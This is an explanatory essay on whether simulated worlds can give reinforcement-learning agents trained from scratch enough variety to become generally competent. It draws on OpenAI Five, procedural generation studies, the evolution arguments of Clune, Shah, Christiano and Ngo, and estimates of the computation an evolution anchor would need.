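# Can simulated environments supply the variety that learning from scratch needs?

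## Learning from scratch, simulated worlds and the question of variety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and summarise text. Some hope to use it to reach general machine intelligence with little or no human data. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, described an ambitious version of this plan, in which an algorithm starts from almost nothing and learns its own network design, way of learning and training environments. He considered the environments the hardest of these to get right and the least studied. They are also the subject of a dispute, because the agents would need far more experience than the physical world can supply in time, so most of it would have to come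 from simulation.

### How an agent learns from its own experience

The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It may be a physical room, a video game or a page of code. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy describes the exchange as a loop. At time t the agent has an internal state zₜ, its memory of what has happened so far. Its policy π, the learned rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, picks an action aₜ = π(zₜ). The environment returns an observation oₜ₊₁, the agent updates its memory, zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), and the loop repeats.

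The agent receives a reward r, a single number, with each observation, and the choice of what to reward sets its goal, as the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The usual measure is the return, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

An agent in a maze might observe the squares around it, step in any of four directions, and earn a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent learns from scratch if its training starts from random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside its neural network) and uses only its own experience, with no human text, demonstrations or pretrained model. At first, such an agent moves haphazardly and earns 0 at every step until it reaches the exit by luck.

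Even then it has learned little, because the reward carries so little information. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a weaker form of supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program receives the correct answer for every example. Our agent receives only a score, and has to work out which of its two hundred steps deserved the credit. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) adds two difficulties. The effects of an action may unfold over many later steps, so an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward will do badly. The agent's actions also determine what data it sees next. As the policy improves, old data no longer reflects how the agent behaves, so many methods need a steady supply of fresh experience.

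OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one "hero", try to destroy a building in the other team's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the agent makes some 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, each among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A chess game usually lasts 80 moves, with about 35 legal choices at each. The system learned by self-play, meaning it trained against copies or earlier versions of itself. The newest policy played itself in 80% of games and older policies in the rest.

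OpenAI Five "starts out totally random, wandering around the map," Greg Brockman of OpenAI told PCGamesInsider.biz. It learned basic skills after a couple of hours, but reaching a world-class level took about 45,000 years of play by OpenAI's count, completed in ten months. Brockman said a human professional practices for up to 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of unbroken play, so OpenAI Five needed roughly 20,000 times as much practice. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions by two games to none.

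NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* quotes OpenAI's statement that the system used "no human data". This is true of the policy's training data, and OpenAI Five counts as learning from scratch in the sense used here. But people helped in other ways. Berner and colleagues scripted the order in which heroes bought items, and they used team members' knowledge of the game to write a reward function that also rewarded intermediate achievements such as gathering resources. They judged these extra rewards important to the result.

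### Why the experience has to be simulated

A thousand robots would need 45 years to gather 45,000 years of experience, even if none of them wore out. Training in the real world can also be dangerous, because a car with an untrained policy steers at random and endangers everyone near it. A simulated car can crash a million times without hurting anyone, for only the cost of the electricity.

Simulators can also run faster than real time, but Berner and colleagues ran each Dota game at about half real time, because they found that slightly more than twice as many games then fitted on the same machines. The gain came from running many games in parallel, so PCGamesInsider.biz's statement that the agents played at a "vastly accelerated rate" fits their total play but not the speed of each game. OpenAI's average of 250 years of play per day, at half speed, implies roughly 180,000 simultaneous games.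 An earlier version of the system, which OpenAI ran at 180 years a day, already used 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores.

Simulated experience is cheap per hour but expensive in total, and a world more complex than Dota would raise the computing cost of each of the billions of steps in training. The Dota agents received lists of numbers, such as the health and position of each unit, instead of the screen image, partly because drawing the image for every training game would have multiplied the computing bill many times over.

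### Three meanings of "complexity"

People who argue over whether a simulated world is complex enough may be talking about its variety, its fidelity, or how much there is to discover in it. A world can have a lot of one and little of the others.

The variety of a set of training environments is the number of different situations and tasks it contains that call for different skills. A single maze has almost no variety, so an agent that trains on it can memorise "left, left, right, straight on" and score perfectly without learning anything about mazes. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports this behaviour in agents that trained on one level of a game called Zelda. They came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below a random policy on other levels.

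The obvious remedy is to train on many mazes made by procedural generation, in which an algorithm with random inputs creates the levels or maps. Even a thousand may well be too few. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The problem was worse in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used random mazes up to 25 squares on a side and showed the agent only the nine-by-nine patch around itself. Even after training on 20,000 mazes, the agent did considerably better on familiar mazes than on new ones.

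*Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points the other way. Its agent trained on only 100 mazes, none larger than 13 by 13 cells, then found more than 90% of its targets in new mazes of 21 by 21. The test was easier because the agent had a map of each maze and up to 4,500 steps for the search. But the result suggests that the number of levels is a poor measure of variety. The agent had to learn to match its surroundings to a map, and that skill is the same in every maze. By the definition above, a thousand mazes have less variety than a set of three tasks made up of one maze, one river to cross and one lock to pick.

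Fidelity is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches that of the part of the world it represents. Suppose the thousand mazes have doors that vanish when the agent touches them. An agent that has mastered all of these mazes will not know how to open a real door, which may have a handle or open towards it, and training on another thousand mazes with vanishing doors will not help. An exact replica of one corridor, correct down to the friction of the hinges, has the opposite problem, because the agent again has only one route to memorise. How much the false doors matter depends on what the agent is meant to learn. They prevent it from learning to open doors, but they may not harm its habit of remembering where it has already been. Much of the disagreement about simulated worlds is over which of these cases is typical.

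How much an agent can discover in a single world also matters. In our first maze, the agent soon learns the shortest route, and further training then teaches it nothing. Suppose we add a second agent and reward it for shutting doors in the first one's path. The walls and rules stay the same, but each time one agent improves, the other's old habits stop working and it has something new to learn. Self-play in Go or Dota works this way.

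Dota also shows how far learning from scratch can go without much variety. OpenAI Five trained on one map, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The skill it learned was specific to Dota. When the publisher changed the rules, the team carried over the old network by a procedure they called surgery and trained it further on the new version. Even within this one game, they had to add variety by randomising the heroes and their items so that the agent could cope with the range of strategies human opponents would try.

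### Open-ended learning and general competence

A maze generator also stops providing useful variety, though later. Once the agent can solve any maze of the kind, it learns nothing from the next ten thousand. Open-ended learning is training in which new, learnable challenges keep appearing without a fixed final task; Clune speaks of algorithms that "endlessly innovate". The challenges must be learnable because a program can easily produce ever larger mazes that are new but too hard for the agent to learn from. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes one way to keep challenges within reach. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, looks for combinations of level and opponent on which the agent's estimated regret is high. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best result it could have had. It is zero on a level that nobody could solve and on one that the agent already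 plays perfectly.

General competence means success on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, including tasks outside the simulator in which the agent trained. The usual argument for expecting varied worlds to produce it is that memorisation stops being enough. In the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo observed that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb, whereas a wide range of environments requires something more efficient. His post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* treats it as an open question whether many environments would push agents towards general intelligence or only rare ones would. The argument that such environments are rare draws on the history of AI research, in which programs trained on supposed hallmarks of intelligence, such as difficult games, turned out to be narrow.

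Testing for competence starts with held-out tasks, which the experimenter keeps out of training. For the maze agent, these would be new mazes from the same generator, then perhaps larger ones, then mazes that a person designed. Samvelyan's agents, for instance, trained on generated racetracks and then drove on copies of Formula 1 circuits.

Success on held-out tasks rules out plain memorisation, but an agent can still exploit regularities in the generator. The random mazes in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* came from Kruskal's algorithm, which connects squares without forming loops. In a maze without loops, an agent that follows the wall on one side will always reach the exit, so it could pass every held-out test from that generator this way. In an ordinary office building, the same trick may send it round the same block of rooms for ever. Only tests outside the simulator,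 such as a maze from a different program, another game or a physical building, would reveal this. Researchers run such tests much less often, and for many simulated worlds it is hard to say what a fair test would be.

### The question and the kinds of evidence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2019 that people could affordably build simulated worlds rich and varied enough for agents learning from scratch in them to become generally competent. He guessed that Neural MMO, a simulated world with many learning agents, was nowhere near complex enough. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had argued that the other agents in such a world provide most of the needed complexity without designers having to build it in.

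Nobody has run the decisive experiment, so the evidence is indirect. Biological evolution is the one known case of a process without a teacher producing general intelligence, so Clune calls it an existence proof. But Earth supplied accurate physics, varied habitats and many competing organisms all at once, and we cannot tell from the outcome alone which of these was needed. Researchers can estimate how much computation it takes to simulate a given amount of detail, and can prove limits on how badly a policy performs when its simulator is wrong, but these results are only as reliable as the assumption about which details matter.

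Simulated populations come closest to testing Christiano's claim, since they supply other agents and little else. But if such a population stops producing anything new, the cause may be the world, the learning algorithm or too short a run. Experiments that vary only the number of training worlds isolate the effect of variety, though their test tasks usually come from the same family of simulators. Training robots in simulation and then using them in the physical world tests the simulation's fidelity, though on narrow skills such as walking or grasping.

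Learned simulators and language models also provide evidence about variety, but both loosen the condition that agents learn from scratch. Learned simulators are neural networks that predict what follows an action. They might offer more variety than programmers can write by hand, but that variety comes from recordings of the real world. Language models have the broadest abilities of any AI systems so far, and they acquired them first of all from human text. This is good evidence that varied data can produce general abilities, but it gives little reason to think an agent could find the same variety in a world without people.

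## Arguments from evolution: what did the real world supply?

Natural selection keeps the variants that leave more offspring. Without any plan, over more than three billion years on Earth, it led to people who can do algebra. Clune, Shah, Christiano and Ngo have all drawn conclusions about simulated worlds from this one case. Their conclusions differ because they disagree about which features of the Earth were responsible for this result.

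### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Clune contrasts two routes to general machine intelligence. In the usual one, which he calls manual, researchers discover building blocks one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually combine them. These blocks include convolutions, which apply the same small filter across every part of an image, and attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Clune prefers a route in which an AI-generating algorithm searches for both the blocks and the way to combine them.

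Clune calls the three parts of this search pillars. The first is designing the network, where the algorithm might discover convolutions or attention without a programmer putting them in. The second is finding a way to learn, which researchers call meta-learning. An outer training process tries out ways of learning and keeps those that let the network pick up new tasks quickly. Meta-learning needs a supply of tasks, which a person normally chooses. In the third pillar, the algorithm generates the tasks as well. POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that run them, does this on a small scale.

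His main reason for optimism is an argument from evolution:

- Natural selection is a very simple algorithm.
- Given a vast amount of computation (counting the lives of all the organisms as computation) and a complex and varied environment, it produced general intelligence.
- Therefore a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence if it has enough computation and the right environment.

The conclusion follows, and nobody in this dispute rejects it. But it leaves open which features of the environment were needed.

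Clune also makes a stronger claim, that the AI-generating route might arrive sooner than the manual one because researchers would have fewer building blocks to find. That depends on how much computing the search takes and where the environments come from. Evolution is a poor guide to the second question. Organisms changed one another's surroundings as they evolved, but selection never had to produce gravity, weather or chemistry, which existed before the first cell. Either the AI-generating algorithm or a programmer has to make substitutes for them.

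Clune thinks the choice of substitute for the real world matters. Researchers had tried to get endless novelty from agents alone, through self-play and through artificial life, in which populations of simple digital organisms compete and reproduce. Clune suggests, as one of several possible explanations, that both stalled because the non-living part of the environment stayed the same. The agents improved, but the board or terrain did not change, so they eventually had little left to learn from it.

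### Shah's objection

Shah summarised Clune's paper for other AI safety researchers in 2019. He agreed that its plan was a natural one to pursue, with computing power growing so fast, but objected that most of the environments would have to be simulated. He thought the complexity of the real world was "quite crucial", and that simulated worlds with enough of it would be very difficult to build.

This conclusion is modest, since "harder than it looks" doesn't mean "impossible". It depends mostly on the claim that the real world's complexity was crucial, for which Shah gave no argument. He called his verdict on Neural MMO an intuition. The claim also has the same weakness as Clune's argument, since nobody has watched evolution run for a comparable time in a simpler world.

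The kind of complexity he meant also matters. If he meant fidelity, down to the behaviour of individual molecules, no computer could provide it, but it is hard to see why a mouse would need it. If he meant variety (forests, shores and deserts, each rewarding different skills), the difficulty is mostly in designing the environments, which Clune proposes to automate in his third pillar. He may also have meant that the real world always has more to discover. For example, a stone can be used as a hammer, a weight or a source of sparks, though no one planned these uses.

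### Christiano's argument: other organisms and crude physics

Christiano had already argued in an interview that most of the real world's complexity either arises without extra effort or is unnecessary.

He thought other organisms supplied almost all of the complexity that matters, and including them takes no extra computation. A simulated evolution has to run a large population of agents anyway, because selection works by comparing them. If the agents share a world, each one's progress creates new problems for the others, as the door-shutting agent did in the maze. The challenges then keep pace with the agents' abilities, which would be very hard for a designer to arrange by hand.

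Christiano thought a simulation could leave out the detail of real physics. He granted that the physical environment is very rich, and that quantum field theory, physicists' best account of matter, takes enormous computation to simulate, but he did not think this kind of richness draws out intelligence. He gave the example of how materials break. Suppose branches in a simulator snap under a load according to a complicated formula that a programmer made up. An ape deciding whether a branch will bear its weight has to learn from experience in either world, and the invented formula gives it about as much practice as real physics does. The substitute fails only once people begin to build technology that depends on how materials really behave, and "by that point," he said, "the game is already over."

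If both claims hold, a simulated world needs many capable agents but only rough physics, and Shah's problem would be far smaller. When a reader raised these arguments, Shah replied that he knew of them and disagreed, but had not written up his reasons.

### What happens once there is technology

Christiano's argument depends on when technology begins. The argument is strong if technology begins with metals, because the first people to smelt copper already had brains like ours, so the chemistry of ore can't have been among the things that selected for intelligence.

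Stone tools are more than two million years old, and our ancestors' brains have more than doubled in size since the early tools were made. Striking a sharp flake from a piece of flint depends on how flint fractures. If toolmaking was one of the reasons larger brains were an advantage, then the physical behaviour of materials contributed to their evolution.

Christiano answers that toolmakers in a simulated world would simply learn to work simulated flint. The rule for how it fractures need not be accurate, as long as it is regular enough to learn and complicated enough to reward skill. This seems right for a single tool but is less clear for a whole tradition of toolmaking, because real stone does much more than fracture. It also holds heat, grinds grain, sinks nets and takes a polish, all because of the same physics. A programmer who writes a rule for fracture gets only fracture. The real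 world supplied many uses that nobody had to foresee, and these could matter even if the accuracy did not.

A simulator's false physics matters less if its agents can keep learning after they leave it. An agent with only a fixed set of skills would be helpless with real materials. But evolution gave people brains that learn, and they worked out metallurgy without having evolved for it. If simulated evolution also produces learners, which is the aim of Clune's second pillar, they can study real physics afterwards. False physics would still matter more for learners that have come to rely heavily on the regularities of their first world; a creature from a world where nothing ever rolls, for example, might be slow to understand a ball.

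### Does the rest of the world have to change?

Clune's and Christiano's views are hard to reconcile. If Christiano is right that other agents supply nearly all of the useful complexity, a population in a simple, unchanging world should keep setting itself new problems, but Clune thinks such populations eventually stop doing so.

Go seems to support Clune's position. In self-play, the opponent keeps improving while the board stays the same, and this has produced players that are far better at Go than any human but can do nothing else. Christiano could reply that Go players interact only by taking turns placing stones. Animals can hide, bluff, steal, share, form alliances and teach their young, so they have much more to discover by interacting with one another.

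But most of these possibilities depend on the surroundings, because other agents multiply the variety that the world already offers. An animal can hide only if there is something to hide behind, and stealing food is worthwhile only where food keeps long enough to be worth storing. A bare plain offers very little variety to multiply. If a hundred agents there can only move and strike, their contest will be about moving and striking, however clever they become. If the plain also had caves, a winter, and a nut that takes some skill to crack, the agents would have shelter to fight over, a reason to hoard, and a technique worth teaching.

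This suggests a position between a faithful copy of the Earth and a few rough rules with a large population. The non-living world may need to offer many things to do, without any of them being simulated accurately.

Christiano once said that it is quite difficult to get a set of environments as broad as the one a mouse faces, a remark that fits this question better than his main argument does. He was discussing how to test whether an AI system has the abilities of a mouse, but training one would presumably require similar breadth, and much of a mouse's world consists of things other than mice.

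*A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* takes up the same issue in terms of computation. Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, had used an estimate of the computation evolution performed as one guide to how much general AI might need. The post objects that the environment may be as complex as the brains within it, or more so, in which case simulating the brains is only part of the computation required. It also offers a useful question: what is the least detailed world in which natural selection might still be expected to produce intelligent life? Shah would answer that it is fairly detailed and Christiano that it is coarse, but neither has given an estimate.

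### Easy paths and hard paths

In a 2020 post on environments as a bottleneck, Ngo instead asks how common suitable environments are, whatever makes them suitable.

He pictures training as movement through a landscape. A network has parameters θ, and its loss L(θ) measures how badly it does in the training environment, so for a reinforcement learner a low loss means a high return. Training by gradient descent repeats a small step downhill,

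θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the length of the step. Somewhere in this landscape lie the parameters of a generally intelligent agent. Ngo wants to know how much lower the ground is there than elsewhere, and whether steps downhill from an ordinary starting point lead there or end in some hollow along the way.

In mazes without loops, following the wall is a local optimum. An agent that builds a map in its memory would get out faster, but a partial map is no use, and early attempts at building one would make the agent slower than following the wall. Training may therefore stop at wall-following.

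The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments general intelligence does dramatically better than anything else, and training can reach it by following the loss downhill. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones made up of many separate tasks. Shah's summary of Ngo's post adds that hard paths could be true even if general intelligence were the best possible policy almost everywhere, because training won't find the best policy if other routes downhill are steeper. Ngo assumes that researchers will not build much knowledge into their networks and that training methods will stay fairly similar to today's. The assumption about methods matters because a perfect optimiser would find the best policy whatever the path to it.

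#### The evidence from games

Ngo's main argument for hard paths is that people expected chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but work on them produced narrow programs. Ngo argues that networks become good at exactly what they receive feedback on, and that large ones can memorise even random feedback. We have no reliable way to reward a network for doing a task in a way that will carry over to very different tasks.

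How much this counts depends on why the games failed. Christiano offered an explanation more favourable to simulation in the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future civilisations* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He observed that conscious reasoning involves very little computation, perhaps a hundred operations a second at best, while the processes underneath it use vastly more. Humans didn't evolve to play board games, so their brains are large but badly suited to them. He guessed that evolution could produce much smaller animals that played such games much better than people do. If so, chess never required general intelligence, and the failure of chess programs to acquire it shows a limitation of chess rather than of simulated environments in general.

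A single game also has almost no variety, so results from games are a weak test of varied worlds. Ngo anticipates this reply. He says researchers can train on a wide range of tasks, but never on anything near the full range they would want a general system to handle. They can also use regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. He expects regularisation to help, but doubts that anyone yet understands how preventing overfitting relates to the kind of generalisation that lets people do mathematics.

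His warning to designers is harder to answer. He says that anyone who believes their tasks demand general intelligence should ask how they differ from the earlier researchers who believed the same about theirs.

#### Animals with bigger brains

Ngo also offers a thought experiment in which any given animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, without its brain becoming larger or heavier or needing more energy. Its body stays the same and only its brain evolves. Ngo asks how many species would be able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws after a hundred million years without human contact.

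If easy paths to intelligence like ours are common, many species should reach it given the chance. Ngo expects that most would instead acquire extra skills that suit their way of life and stop there. Some species are too solitary to benefit much from communication. Others can't hold or use complex tools, and some might soon learn to exploit other animals so well that further intelligence would gain them little. One reader of the post suggested elephants as the example, since they are long-lived, social, large-brained and able to manipulate objects, and their surroundings are not so unlike those of early humans. Ngo accepted the example but said it is only weak evidence that elephants did not develop our kind of intelligence. He said his argument rests on the claim that they would not have done so given the chance.

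Christiano is more hopeful about animals. He told Wiblin and Harris that if every animal larger than a lizard died, lizards would more likely than not give rise to a spacefaring civilisation in the time life on Earth has left, though he stressed that this was far from certain. The two guesses are compatible, since Christiano's lizards have hundreds of millions of years, a planet without large competitors, and bodies that can evolve, so their descendants might have hands. If he is right, the Earth leads to intelligence fairly dependably, by more than one route. That would encourage anyone able to simulate the Earth, but it would tell us little about simpler worlds.

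Monkeys are a more awkward case for Christiano. He has said that monkeys, left for long enough, would probably not build a spacefaring civilisation. He attributes this to their social life (how they imitate one another, how their culture accumulates and how often they forget things) rather than to stupidity. Yet monkeys have real physics and plenty of other monkeys. If that is not enough, the kind of social life simulated agents have matters a great deal, and simply putting many of them together may not work.

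A designer might be able to reward the accumulation of culture directly. Christiano thinks that the ability to build up knowledge over generations appeared late because evolution was not selecting strongly for it, and that cruder civilisations could have come earlier if it had been. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* proposes a test of this. If the ability came late only because selection for it was weak, a relatively short period of selection specifically for the beginnings of culture, say 100,000 years, should make chimpanzees and many other species much better at it. If no such change is available, the gap between chimpanzees and people comes from the fitness landscape itself, and rewarding culture in simulated agents would not remove it. Nobody can run the experiment on chimpanzees, so for now it mainly shows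 what each side would have to predict.

#### What a designer would have to supply

Ngo lists features of our ancestors and their surroundings that may have pushed them towards general intelligence: large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, detecting people who break norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. He expects the true list to be longer.

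Six of these ten features concern relations with other members of the species, or seven counting the voice. That is roughly what Christiano would predict, and Ngo himself has called the potential importance of environments with many agents a central example of a useful insight in this area. But few of the six appear automatically when a simulation has many agents. Simulated agents have no long childhood unless someone gives them one, and they will not teach unless the world contains something worth teaching and the pupil can learn it faster from another agent than alone. If intelligence required all ten features together, it would be hard to reproduce by luck.

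The other items on the list are physical, and Ngo and Christiano disagree about them. Ngo expects most animals to fail partly because their limbs aren't flexible enough to benefit from general tool use. He thinks flexible interaction with objects will be very difficult to simulate, and wrote in 2020 that even the best video games were far from it. An axe in a game fells trees because a programmer wrote a rule about axes and trees. The player usually can't wedge a door with it, use it as a weight, or take off the head and keep the handle. Made-up rules about how materials break would not fix this, because objects would still have too few ways to affect one another. This seems to me the strongest objection to Christiano's physics, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the physics is.

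Learning to do science might require still more variety. Ngo suggests that a system may need to train on thousands or even millions of example theories before it learns to reason scientifically rather than repeat existing science. A simulated world would need enough hidden regularities for agents to practise on.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Ngo suspects that many people dismiss hard paths because nobody designed the environment that produced humans. It seems unlikely that we would have been so lucky if suitable environments were rare.

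This reasoning overlooks a selection effect, since only planets that produced intelligence have anyone on them to consider the question. Imagine two universes, each with a million planets on which life has begun. In one, intelligence arises on 100,000 of the planets. In the other, it arises on only one, and life on the others never develops more than narrow skills. In both universes, anyone who asks whether their own planet produced intelligence will find that it did, so this observation can't help them tell which universe they are in.

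In terms of probability, let E be the observation that our own environment gave rise to general intelligence. Bayes' rule gives

odds of easy paths after E = odds before E × P(E | easy paths) / P(E | hard paths).

If at least one environment succeeds whichever hypothesis is true, and only observers in successful environments can check, then the probability of observing success is close to 1 under both hypotheses. The ratio of the two probabilities is then about 1, so the observation barely changes the odds.

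Some philosophers would calculate this fraction differently because they accept the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. If each successful planet has the same number of inhabitants, this rule favours the first universe by 100,000 to 1, and our existence becomes strong evidence for easy paths. Ngo's argument therefore depends on rejecting the rule, which philosophers have long disputed for reasons unrelated to simulators.

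By Ngo's reasoning, Clune's existence proof still holds, since one success shows that success is possible, but it doesn't suggest that success is likely. The same reasoning doesn't support Shah's claim either. Observers will find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved whether or not the planet's complexity was essential, so the richness of our own surroundings isn't evidence that intelligence needed it.

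Other species provide only limited evidence. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, so their prospects are not independent of ours, and even distantly related animals may have inherited something that made the difference. Ngo mentions sexual selection, which is ancient, and the limited storage capacity of DNA, which may have acted as natural regularisation by preventing animals from hard-coding narrow habits. Simulated agents would have neither by default, so they might fail to become scientists even if many of the big-brained animals in his thought experiment succeeded.

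### Were environments ever the bottleneck?

One commenter on Ngo's post thought he was wrong to worry about a shortage of environments, since researchers could not yet master the ones they had and so had little reason to build more. In the commenter's view, nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a program that applied the rules correctly. Agents struggled with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a few hundred more Atari games would not have helped. OpenAI's Universe, a large collection of games and other computer tasks, had failed for reasons other than a lack of tasks.

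Ngo replied that this was not very useful evidence, because a system could succeed at existing tasks, such as every Atari game, without being able to do anything else. He proposed asking instead whether researchers with 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence. If they would not, he argued, environments will become the bottleneck unless somebody works on them first. He conceded that the case for environments already being the bottleneck was much weaker.

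I think both were right about what they were measuring. An agent that can't solve *Montezuma's Revenge* has a problem with exploration, and more levels won't fix it. But we can't infer from this what an agent would become if it could learn from any environment we gave it, which is the case that matters for learning from scratch.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had trained in 2020 to predict text, already had many human-like concepts. He thought its architecture was limiting it, not its environment, and that the same text might be enough for general intelligence with a different architecture and learning algorithm. Shah and Ngo saw reasoning as something a network learns because its task rewards it. If a powerful general network learned to predict text without learning to reason, they would take this as a sign that text prediction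 does not require much reasoning. Shah allowed that one could build so much into the architecture that the task hardly mattered, but then the designers would be supplying the intelligence themselves.

Both men nevertheless changed their minds somewhat because of GPT-3. Shah said he had expected general AI later than many of his colleagues did, and a central reason was that hard paths seemed plausible. GPT-3 was more general than he had expected, so he gave more weight to the idea that designing the environment would not be too hard, and he brought his forecast forward. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still compared it to the chess and Go programs because it too did well at its task while arguably being unable to reason, though he called it significantly weaker evidence than those programs. Language models have since become far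 better at reasoning, but their developers now also train them with rewards on mathematics, programming and other tasks, so we cannot tell from this progress how far text prediction alone would have gone.

The "environment" that influenced Shah and Ngo was a very large body of human writing, and Byrnes noted that training on it saved GPT-3 from having to develop language from nothing. Language is hard to evolve because speaking and understanding are each useless without the other. He suspected that problems of this sort were why evolution took so long to reach human intelligence. A model trained on text starts with these problems already solved, but a population of agents learning from scratch would have to solve them itself.

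## Calculations and theorems: the cost of a rich world and the price of an inaccurate one

Nobody has found the least detailed world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, but several people have estimated how much computing power candidate worlds would need. A designer without enough computing power for a detailed world has to accept an inaccurate one. Theorems limit how much performance a policy can lose by learning from slightly wrong rules, and show what an agent must know about a world to succeed at many tasks in it.

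### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology. The evolution anchor, her upper bound, assumes that training will take as much computation as all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out its three factors:

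10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations per second in each = 10⁴¹ operations.

An operation is one sum or multiplication. The typical animal in this estimate is a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons. Seven billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, perform slightly fewer operations than all the worms together, and there were no humans for most of the period. Rounding a billion years, which is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, introduces an error of a factor of three, but this hardly matters when the number of worms is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

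All three factors describe nervous systems. The soil that the worms crawl through costs nothing. Cotra's general formula for training has no term for the environment either:

training computation = F × H × KPᵅ.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. KPᵅ is the number of stretches of that length the model needs for training, which grows with its number of parameters, P. Cotra fitted K and α to evidence from existing networks.

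Leaving out the environment's computation is reasonable for a model that reads text, since fetching the next sentence takes almost none. Cotra was less sure about reinforcement learning in a rich simulated world, but still thought the agents would probably account for most of the computation. She observed that video games and the agents playing them needed similar amounts of computation, and that the agents could get much larger before they ran out of things to learn from the same games.

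Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time and estimated that repeating a billion years of evolution within one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The range is wide because a simulated neuron can be very crude or very detailed. The low end looks like a mistake, since even their simplest neuron model, at one operation per second, gives 10³⁴. At that rate, a year's run takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, close to Cotra's total.

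### What the environment would add

Nuño Sempere objected in a post that Cotra had left out the environment. He thought simulating it could take a trivial amount of extra computation or far more than any supercomputer can do. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow this range but ended up comparing other people's figures.

For their low estimate, they calculated that running one copy of the game Minecraft for a billion years, on hardware that performs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, would add 5 × 10²⁷ operations to the 10⁴¹. A simulation of the global atmosphere would add 4 × 10²⁹. Both amounts are negligible, but neither simulation provides a world for 10²¹ animals. One copy of Minecraft serves at most a few players, and a global weather model divides the air into cells kilometres wide, so trillions of worms would share each cell.

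At the high end of the compute estimates, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating life molecule by molecule. He multiplied 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, added a factor of a million for other organisms and their surroundings, and allowed one operation per atom per second. His total was 10⁶⁰ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one operation per second was far too few, and they were right, because molecular simulations usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time.

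Ege Erdil's estimate lies in between. He treated the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so the Earth's energy supply limits how much computing can have happened on it. After large deductions for inefficiency, he arrived at a limit of 10⁴⁵ operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the energy efficiency of human brains and bodies, which lowered the limit to about 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure.

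However, they doubted that a bound of this kind covers the environment at all. Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, because a simulator has to calculate every detail, such as each bounce of a stone rolling downhill.

Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on estimating the computation needed to simulate the environment. They could have guessed at the simplest environment that would suffice, but their estimate would then have rested on speculation instead of on what evolution did. This seems to me a serious problem for the whole approach. The figure of 10⁴¹ is credible only because a process like the one it describes once happened, and that process included the Earth.

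The most helpful reply to Sempere started instead from a fixed computing budget and estimated what environment it could support. Suppose the simulator can use 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second for the environment, less than half of what the brains use. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each plot of ten metres by ten gets nearly 10¹² operations per second, almost twice what Minecraft needs. Dividing the same budget among ten billion human-sized creatures gives each of them 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which should be enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

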